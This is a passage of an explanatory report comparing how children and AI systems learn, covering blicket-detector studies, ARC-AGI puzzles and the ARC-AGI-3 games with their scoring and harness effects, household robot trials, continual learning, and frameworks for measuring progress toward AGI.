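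Atari games test learning that changes a program's weights. DQN needed hundreds of hours of play, but in 2021 a program called EfficientZero started from random weights and matched or beat the human score on a typical game after about two hours of play. It learned to predict the results of its moves and used the predictions to plan. On Frostbite, however, it reached less than a tenth of the human score. The average result shows that a machine can learn a simple game from about as much play as a person gets, without first training on internet text.

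### Blickets and tools

Children also learn by experimenting, and psychologists study this with a toy called a blicket detector. It is a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. The child has to find out which blocks are blickets.

Suppose a child sees these results:

| Blocks on the box | Result |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing |
| E | Nothing |
| D and F | Lights up |

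If one blicket is enough to activate the box, F must be a blicket and D can't be, but if the box needs two, both must be blickets. In a 2014 study, Christopher Lucas, Alison Gopnik and colleagues first showed children and adults other blocks that made one of these rules clear. Four- and five-year-olds who had seen the two-blicket rule then applied it to the new blocks. Adults were more likely to keep assuming that one blicket was enough.

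Eliza Kosoy, Gopnik and colleagues later compared children with machines on a virtual version of the toy. The children could try any combination and usually gathered useful evidence. Language models of the time struggled to identify the rule even when the researchers described the evidence to them. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose the experiments too. The models did well when one blicket was enough but often failed when the box needed two, so they were biased in the same direction as adults. The bias weakened when the researchers made the models list possible rules and eliminate them one by one.

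These models predate the best reasoning models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about what machines can do now. The 2025 study also complicates Gopnik's thesis that models imitate while children discover. If adults do worse than four-year-olds on this task, a model's failure doesn't show that it falls short of adult intelligence.

The tool-choice study by Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik measures how flexibly people use existing knowledge, not how quickly they learn, because they see nothing new about the objects during the test. In one question, a person has to draw a circle without a compass, and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot would work. Children aged three to seven answered about 85% of the questions correctly, compared with about 95% for adults and 76% for GPT-4, the best model tested.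 The teapot question may be in newer models' training data, so a fair repeat would need new objects.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Suppose the inside of a blue ring turns yellow in one pair. In another, the inside of a blue square turns yellow, but a blue curve with open ends stays the same. The rule is to fill closed shapes with yellow, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid.

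*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which often requires several steps. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the tests and runs competitions.

| Year | System | Test | Score | How it found the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
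| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% | Searched through combinations of hand-written steps |
| 2024 | Best score reported for the competition | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| 2025 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | Practice on artificial puzzles, then test-time training |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | Reasoning in context |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% | Reasoning in context |

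The last two scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). They aren't directly comparable with the competition scores, since competitors had to use much less computing power.

Some systems do fairly well without first being trained on text. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes networks with only 7 million adjustable numbers, called weights, which learn the puzzles by changing those weights. The best known of them, the Tiny Recursive Model, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

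High scores on these two tests may also come partly from practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct codes for ARC-AGI colors, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or explained the codes. This shows the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much that helped its score.

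### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player isn't told the goal or what the actions do, and has to find out by trying them. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and in later ones the player has to combine what they have learned.

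The games are meant to rely only on core knowledge and basic physics, such as the fact that things fall. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also wanted to make it hard to progress by luck, and aimed for random play to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

In this respect the games are like the five-button toy that illustrated Gopnik's thesis. A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so the games test in-context learning.

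### How ARC-AGI-3 compares moves

The score depends on how many moves a model needs to complete each level, compared with people. If people need *h* moves and the model needs *a*, its score for the level is:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A model that needs ten times as many moves as people therefore gets 1% for that level. It can get slightly more than 100% by using fewer moves than people, but this can't make up for levels it fails to complete. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last and add up to 21.

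Suppose people need ten moves for every level, and a model gets stuck halfway through the game:

| Level | Weight | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.19 |
| 4 to 6 | 15 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The model completed three of the game's six levels but scored 8% for the game (1.69 ÷ 21). It would have scored 29% if it had been as efficient as people on those three levels. The overall score is the average over all the games in the set.

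The test counts only moves made in the game. A model can compute for any length of time before each move, or simulate hundreds of alternatives, without lowering its score. The test therefore measures how much experience of the game the model needs, not how much computing power it uses to learn from that experience.

### Who the human players were

The human results come from people ARC Prize paid to play at a test centre in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes them as members of the public with varied ages, education and jobs. They earned about $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they completed, and had one attempt at each game. A model has to match the median number of moves taken by people who completed the level.

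ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept the games that at least two people completed. If each person had a one-in-five chance of completing a particular game, it would still be kept 62% of the time. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of twelve completed another.

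Some people gave up early to try another game, so 42% may understate what they could have done. The baseline is also harder to match on late levels than it sounds, because the median excludes the many weaker players who never reach them.

The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose measures that would produce it. This is a reasonable objection to the 100%, but the choice of measures doesn't explain most of the gap in March. The best model scored 0.5%, while a model that completed 42% of the games using twice as many moves as people would have scored at least 10%.

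None of this shows how a young child would do. The games require no reading, but a five-year-old might struggle to combine several rules on the later levels. The baseline represents typical successful players from the general public, so beating it is a higher standard than matching a young child.

### Why the first models failed

The low scores in March could mean that models couldn't learn the rules, or that they had trouble with the grids. The ARC Prize Foundation argues against the second explanation using an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. On a version of one public game, the model scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and this one let the model use Python to search and reorganise its record of earlier moves. So it could get what it needed from the grids. But on another game, it scored 0% with or without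 the harness.

*DiG-bench* (2026) provides some evidence that space was still part of the problem. It rewrote five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and people lost the efficiency advantage they have in the originals. But some of the rules only make sense in space and couldn't be reproduced exactly, so the text games may also have been easier in other ways.

Searching for a lucky combination can solve some game levels. In a 2025 preview with only a few games, the best entry was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That is far above what the language models scored on the full test in March 2026, but the preview used different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

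### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Six months after the release, models were doing much better. The table shows their scores on the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

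The two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and they differ mostly because the two harnesses handle memory differently. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Its hidden reasoning disappears after each move, so it may have to work out again why it was moving a block to the left. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older material when the record gets too long. These are general features that OpenAI designed for its models, with no instructions for particular games.

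OpenAI had complained about the difference before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled it, and that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing old material tripled the score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that it uses one standard setup to compare companies' models fairly.

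The Standard harness is better for measuring progress between models. Scores on it rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Many reports instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, and TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

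Memory also mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting and 17.5% at "low".

### How Astra learned the games

Astra at its highest reasoning setting, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that models able to complete the games would still need more exploration than people. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

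Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game's rules, the positions of objects and its planned moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards. One found routes, another predicted where the guards would go, and a third compared predictions with what happened.

Comparing predictions with results is close to what Gopnik means by learning like a scientist. Nobody had told Astra the rules, so it had to find them by acting. This is good evidence against the strong claim that language models can't learn causes through experiment, at least in a simple world.

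The grid world is very simple, though. Each cell has an exact position, so Astra's shorthand can describe the grid without losing information, unlike Gemini's descriptions of the pieces in the hexagon puzzle. A child working out how a zip or a tap works has to deal with materials that bend, slip and spill.

Despite its efficiency, Astra also cost more per game than people did. Its 99.9% run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

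### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this general intelligence

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

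One reason is that the games cover much less than this definition does. Each has a fixed goal, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing happens until the player moves. Most human skills involve events that happen whether or not we act, goals that are open to argument, and results that vary. ARC Prize said when it released the test, before Astra did well on it, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

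Another reason for caution is that Astra could have practiced on similar games. ARC Prize keeps the games in the semi-private set off the internet and deliberately made them unlike the public ones, but it can't easily tell whether a company trained a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the private games would still have required some learning. But if it did, the score would overstate how well Astra learns unfamiliar kinds of games.

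### How much experience each learner brings

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that Astra learns as well as a child. Astra may need only 50 moves to learn a game, but it had already trained on vast amounts of text, probably including a great deal about games. On this view, the 50 moves are only a small, final part of what Astra learned from.

The usual reply is that people aren't beginners either. A four-year-old learning snap has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time has learned about matching, taking turns and picking up cards. The adults who played ARC-AGI-3 had been learning for decades, and many had probably played video games. The professional gamer in Lake's Frostbite comparison had also learned a lot beforehand. If we count everything a model learned before the test, we should do the same for the person.

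This reply is correct that a few-tries test can't measure learning from nothing, in people or in machines. But it doesn't show that the two kinds of preparation are equal. The data gap in language is already measured against everything a child has heard since birth, and models trained on only that much usually learn less than the child does.

How much Astra's earlier training matters depends on the question. The claim that machines can't work out unfamiliar rules from a little experience is about trained systems, so Astra's result counts against it despite that training. An employer who wants to know whether a model could learn the company's unusual filing system would also care mainly about the last 50 moves. The training matters more to someone trying to explain how children learn so much by age five, because a machine that needed most of the internet to become a quick learner can't show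 how a child becomes one without it.

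## Robots in homes and agents at work

Toddlers get a lot of practice at moving. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) recorded children aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, six hours of play a day would mean about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. New walkers fell about as often as experienced crawlers but went farther and faster, which may be why babies give up crawling just when they have become good at it. Walkers fall less as they gain experience, which *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* also found in home videos.

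Infants' learning can be surprisingly narrow. In a 1997 study, Karen Adolph put infants who had just begun to walk at the top of a steep slope. As crawlers, they had learned to slide down such slopes safely, but about half the time they now stood up, walked over the edge and fell, and an experimenter had to catch them.

By about three, most children can walk into a house they have never seen, pick up toys they have never handled, and try again if they drop one. Robots have only recently started to do this, and they still fail often, as Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect.

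### From camera images to movement

Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a VLM with an extra network that produces movements. Google's Gemini Robotics models are of this type, and so is π0.7, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it works:

1. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with a few seconds of earlier pictures and the positions of the robot's joints.
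2. It also receives a task, such as "peel vegetables", and the next step, such as "pick up the peeler". Another network can add a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.
3. The VLM processes all of this together.
4. The extra network starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into the next 50 movement commands. On most of the company's robots, that is one second of movement.
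5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model produces a new set from fresh pictures.

If the peeler slips, the model can therefore see this within about half a second and change its plan.

The model is trained much like a language model. For each moment in a recording, training raises the probability the model gives to the movement the robot actually made, given the pictures and the instruction. Developers have usually relied on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Ai and colleagues added failed attempts, earlier models' attempts, videos filmed from a person's viewpoint, and pictures and text from the web.

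Training a model on recordings of failed attempts could teach it to fail, so each robot recording can have labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its operators ask the model for a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

### Physical Intelligence's tests

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier model from the company cleaned kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. π0.7 followed instructions better than its predecessors in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. It was also better when the instructions conflicted with its training data. In the training recordings, robots always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, but π0.7 could often do the reverse when asked.

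π0.7 can also transfer some skills to a different body, which Adolph's new walkers failed to do on the slope. It folded T-shirts on a two-armed industrial robot with 80% success, although the company had collected no folding data for that robot. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, this matches what the company's skilled human operators achieved when they first tried to fold shirts by steering the same robot.

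The company's best-known demonstration, in which a robot had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, is less clear. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when a person gave it instructions. The person didn't steer the robot but did tell it what to do at each step, so the 95% doesn't show that it could do the whole task alone. The task wasn't entirely new either, since The Decoder found that the training data included a different robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside.

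### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

The most informative trial in real homes comes from Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026, it tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. It completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

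Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules, which Figure set in advance. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most one minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel. Figure gave no partial credit and counted an attempt as a failure if a person intervened for safety. The company had trained the robot on the same three chores, but in other places and with other objects.

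A robot can succeed at nearly every step and still finish the whole task only 56% of the time. If it has a 96% chance of picking up each of 14 toys, it will clear the room about 56% of the time. Allowing one retry after each miss, with the same chance of success, would raise that to about 98%. In one scene from the roughly four hours of video that Figure released, the robot misses the last object, changes its angle and tries again. The scene is evidence that the robot can recover from a miss, but only the results of the 420 attempts can be used to estimate how often it finishes.

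The robot is also slow. It took more than five minutes to fold four towels in a video that ifeng's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes.

Before learning the chores, the model trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. An otherwise identical model without this training succeeded in only about 9% of attempts. Levi reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it adds 16,000 hours of video, the time a four-year-old has spent awake, in less than eight hours. The results are evidence that watching people can help robots act in unfamiliar places, but not that robots can learn to do so from as little experience as a child has.

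Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results come from Figure itself and have not been peer reviewed. Figure doesn't claim to have solved general household robotics.

### The BEHAVIOR challenge

Independent testing is easier in simulation, because every team's robot can face the same scenes. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, run from Stanford, has simulated robots do household tasks that involve moving between rooms, opening things and handling several objects. In 2026 it supplied 200 human demonstrations for each of the 100 tasks, 1,950 hours in total. People recorded the demonstrations by remote control, but the robots act on their own in the test.

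The table gives results on test scenes that the teams couldn't see in advance. The 2025 score comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and the 2026 scores come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

| | Tasks | Test scenes | Time limit, compared with the average human time | Completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 500 | 2 times | 12.4% |
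| 2026 runner-up (Yelin He and colleagues) | 100 | 2,000 | 1.5 times | 41.2% |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 2,000 | 1.5 times | 48.2% |

The two years used different tasks, but results also improved on the 2025 tasks. On public scenes for those 50 tasks, the 2026 runner-up completed 38.1%, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, even though the runner-up had less time.

The runner-up uses a world model that predicts the next video frames together with the robot's movements. Its main network receives input from only the present and two earlier moments, spanning two seconds. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot takes out the food, so a separate network estimates how much of the task is done.

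Yelin He and colleagues also tailored the system to the competition by dividing the 100 tasks into 17 groups and training extra weights for each group. This raised the success rate from 21.3% to 26.9% in one comparison. The final scores therefore don't show how well the robot would do on tasks outside the competition.

A familiar task can change in a way that a person would hardly notice. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on another entry, describes a task with a tray of bacon in a fridge. The tray was on the same shelf in all 199 training demonstrations, but in seven of the ten public test scenes it was on a lower shelf, about 41 cm down. A child would look down, but a model that learns by copying demonstrations may have learned to reach for the usual shelf.

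General-purpose language models can now control these robots too. On 14 tasks that were hard for the team's VLA, GPT-6 Astra earned 64% of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished tasks, while the VLA earned 11%. In a different system that Yelin He and colleagues describe, Astra used notes from the demonstrations and fully completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. But preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes per task on average, compared with about six minutes for the human demonstrations.

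### Robots that people can buy or hire

Home robots are also on sale, but their makers' claims are harder to check. 1X, a humanoid robot company, advertises its NEO robot for $20,000 or $499 a month. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 1X says US deliveries start in 2026. The robot will arrive with only basic abilities, and owners can schedule remote supervision by an expert for harder tasks. A customer who comes home to a clean kitchen therefore can't tell from the result how much the robot did by itself. To judge this, we would need success rates with and without the expert.

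Robots that do one job for a business have a simpler task. Nakamura (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, reports that Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's technology to fold laundry at a shop in San Francisco, and that Ultra uses it to pack orders in warehouses.

Physical Intelligence itself says that real-world applications "are not easy" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

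### Whether robots need touch

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks current training methods won't give humanoid robots skilled hands. He argued this in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

He begins by pointing out that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone (Fortune, 2025). Someone doing up a button behind their neck can't see it and has to rely on their fingertips. Video of people's hands doesn't record what they feel, so a robot that learns from video has to learn to handle objects without knowing what the hands felt. If touch is essential, more video won't make up for the missing information.

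Figure is betting that robots need a vast record of human behavior. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains the company's reasoning that language models kept improving because the internet supplied a similarly vast amount of human data.

Some of the best evidence against Brooks comes from π0.7, which peels vegetables, folds laundry and makes espresso using cameras and the positions of its joints. This shows that robots can do some delicate work without a sense like human touch. But these robots have simple pinching grippers, and their wrist cameras show much of what they are holding. Finding a key at the bottom of a bag would be a better test of Brooks's claim. He expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but thinks they won't look like today's robots or like people.

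### Why new training damages old skills

Continual learning means gaining lasting skills from experience without losing old ones. Children do this every day, but most AI systems can't do it after release because their weights stay fixed.

Developers could keep training the weights, but the same weights contribute to many skills, so improving one skill can damage another. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this happens:

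output = *a* × first input + *b* × second input

The old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. The new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0.

| | *a* | *b* | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the old task | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After more training on the new task only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both tasks | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

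In the new task, *b* has no effect on the output, so training changes only *a*. The model then gets the new task right and the old one wrong, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The last row shows that the model was capable of both tasks but could learn them together only by continuing to practise the old one.

This is why the models trained on speech from individual children's homes were retrained on earlier speech at the end of each day. But a large language model has so many skills that retraining it on all of them each time it learns something new would take a lot of computation.

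Another method is to freeze the old weights and add new ones, as Yelin He and colleagues did for their 17 groups of tasks. This protects the original model, but the system must then choose the right set of extra weights for each situation, and training one set doesn't improve the others.

Changing the weights also makes mistakes harder to undo. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that if a model looks up harmful information in a document, someone can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights.

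### Why employees improve and models mostly don't

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's inability to learn and improve over time is a major obstacle to it doing most office work. In 2025, he wrote that Claude 4 Opus could tidy up transcripts for him, but he still hired a person because the model couldn't learn his preferences and get better at the job. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that the problem is important, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic about solving it.

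Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the way companies train AI models shows how far the models are from learning like people. Companies pay for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel before release. He thought this would be unnecessary if models could learn on the job as employees do.

One reply is that a company has to teach the model Excel only once, and millions of people can then use the result. That makes slow learning acceptable for skills that many customers share. Teaching the model once doesn't help with the habits of a particular office, which a new employee picks up from a few colleagues over several months.

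Developers give models notes and long contexts. An agent can save what it has learned in a file, and a fresh copy can read the file the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks such methods won't produce radical improvement but could work for the kinds of preferences Patel wanted a model to learn. A note such as "keep the speaker's jokes" might fix a transcript as well as changing the model's weights would.

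Notes help a model only if it uses them at the right times. *When Memories Get Good* describes a test in which Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a note about an apple when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the note. The essay predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will make this form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (October 2026), AI agents practised six hard household tasks from the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, with 128 attempts at each. After each run, another model gave detailed feedback. A fresh copy of the agent then started with the saved files and attempted ten test scenes. It earned 46.5% of the available credit on average, ranging from 9% on one task to 100% on another. So one copy can pass useful lessons to the next through files. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent could keep adding lessons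 for months in a home where the furniture and the family's habits change.

Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines a beginner who tries the saxophone, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another beginner. The second beginner would know what to avoid but still couldn't play.

Long contexts keep more detail than notes, but they use a lot of memory. Patel estimates that one version of Llama 3 uses 320 kilobytes per token and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. A model given video of everything an employee saw in six months of 40-hour weeks would need to store about a billion tokens, or more than 300 terabytes. Newer designs can compress the record, and an agent that works mainly with text would have far less to store. But Patel thinks that compressing experience into general lessons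 is part of what makes people good at learning, so keeping every detail might not be ideal even if there were enough memory.

Patel suggests moving the lessons into the weights through a method called on-policy self-distillation. If a model had worked at a company for a week and had the whole week in its context, training would adjust its weights until it made similar predictions without that context. Nobody would have to score the model's work, and the aim is to change the weights only as much as the lesson requires. Patel imagines models learning from week-long sessions like this by the end of 2027, so he regards the lack of continual learning as a problem that researchers may soon solve.

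For now, AI agents seem to improve little on the job. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. This is a newsletter's general impression, not a measurement, and it may underrate systems that make good use of notes. A company could test it by giving the same agent similar work in its first week and its sixth month, with and without its notes, without changing the underlying model.

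### What systems at work reveal

Only systems in regular use can provide that kind of evidence, because a benchmark usually ends within minutes or hours. Regular use also reveals practical problems that nobody thought to test for. During a ten-month pilot at BMW's factory in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. Market Business News reports that BMW also mentioned extra safety barriers and better 5G coverage. Some of Physical Intelligence's early customers also had connection problems, which could stop a robot from working in a home even if it scored 100% in a simulated kitchen.

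But the companies that run these systems mostly decide what the public sees. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a customer's robot at twice its real speed, with a label that viewers can easily miss. A video of a single success also doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

Yelin He and colleagues measured how much selecting the best results can raise a robot's apparent success rate. Their simulated robot completed 40.9% of its attempts. Taking the best result for each task from all their past tests raised the figure to 55.2%, and taking the best result for each scene raised it to 79.5%. They clearly labelled these higher figures as cherry-picked. A company that used the same selected results in a film could make a robot that fails more than half the time appear to succeed about four times out of five.

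Self-reported scores can also be misleading even when teams don't deliberately select which results to report. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a success rate of 45.4% for its BEHAVIOR system on the public scenes, but the system scored 32.0% in the official test on private scenes. The team may have adjusted the system to suit the public scenes. Yelin He and colleagues' system did about equally well on both sets of scenes.

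Figure left itself less room to select favorable results by fixing its grading rules in advance and counting every safety intervention as a failure. But it chose the three chores itself, and none involved a hot stove or a toddler walking in front of the robot.

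## Overall scores, expert surveys and past forecasts

A robot's success rate at three chores is little help in judging how far AI is from matching people overall. Researchers have tried to judge that distance by adding up scores for many abilities, and by asking one another when AI will match people. Some older forecasts gave dates that have passed, so we can also check how accurate those forecasts were.

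### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of mental abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by grouping abilities according to patterns in more than a century of test results. For example, people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others.

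Each of the ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum total of 100, and the researchers divide the points among narrower tasks. Vision, for example, has 4 points for perception, 3 for generating pictures and short videos, 2 for visual reasoning (such as working out which flat pattern folds into a cube) and 1 for scanning a complex picture, as in a maze. GPT-5 scored 2 points each for perception and generation and none for the other two.

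| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

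The long-term memory tasks include naming someone the system met yesterday, summarising the end of a story it read yesterday, and following a procedure it learned earlier in the week. Neither model earned a point. Young children do things like this all the time. Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory perhaps the most significant bottleneck for AI.

A current model would probably get a higher total than GPT-5, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 scores. GPT-5 scored zero on working out unstated rules from feedback, which GPT-6 Astra did well in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and newer models have improved a lot at picture puzzles.

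Anyone can grade a newer model, because the framework describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. But graders could disagree about whether an agent's saved notes count as memory, and one who accepted them might give the agent several points where a stricter grader would give none. Relying on notes is an example of what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength, such as a long context, to make up for a weakness.

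### Why an average can hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory. It would total 90%, but they say it would suffer from a form of "amnesia". The total would be misleading because many jobs need all the abilities at once. An accountant who reasons perfectly but forgets every client overnight can't do 90% of an accountant's work. The researchers therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

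The total also depends on how much each ability counts. GPT-5 would score 32% if long-term memory made up half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63% if long-term memory didn't count. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

The framework is a poor guide to the gap between AI and a young child because it leaves out touch and movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six physical or sensory domains that psychologists recognise but the framework excludes. Reading, writing and mathematics account for 20 of the 100 points, and most five-year-olds would earn few of those. A five-year-old might well score lower than GPT-5, even though the child can remember yesterday, climb stairs and do up a coat.

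### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a method that avoids a total. They worked at Google DeepMind, and their list of ten faculties overlaps with the one above but adds attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The method has three steps:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions it can't have seen in training.
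2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms.

A system that scores below the median adult on even one faculty has a significant weakness, so excellent mathematics can't make up for poor memory.

Comparing a system with a whole sample of people also makes its failures at easy tasks more visible. Suppose nearly every adult answers at least 98 of 100 simple questions about hidden objects correctly, and a model answers 95 correctly. The model's score is high, but lower than nearly every adult's. The same can happen in tests of many skills that children have by age five, because nearly all adults have those skills too.

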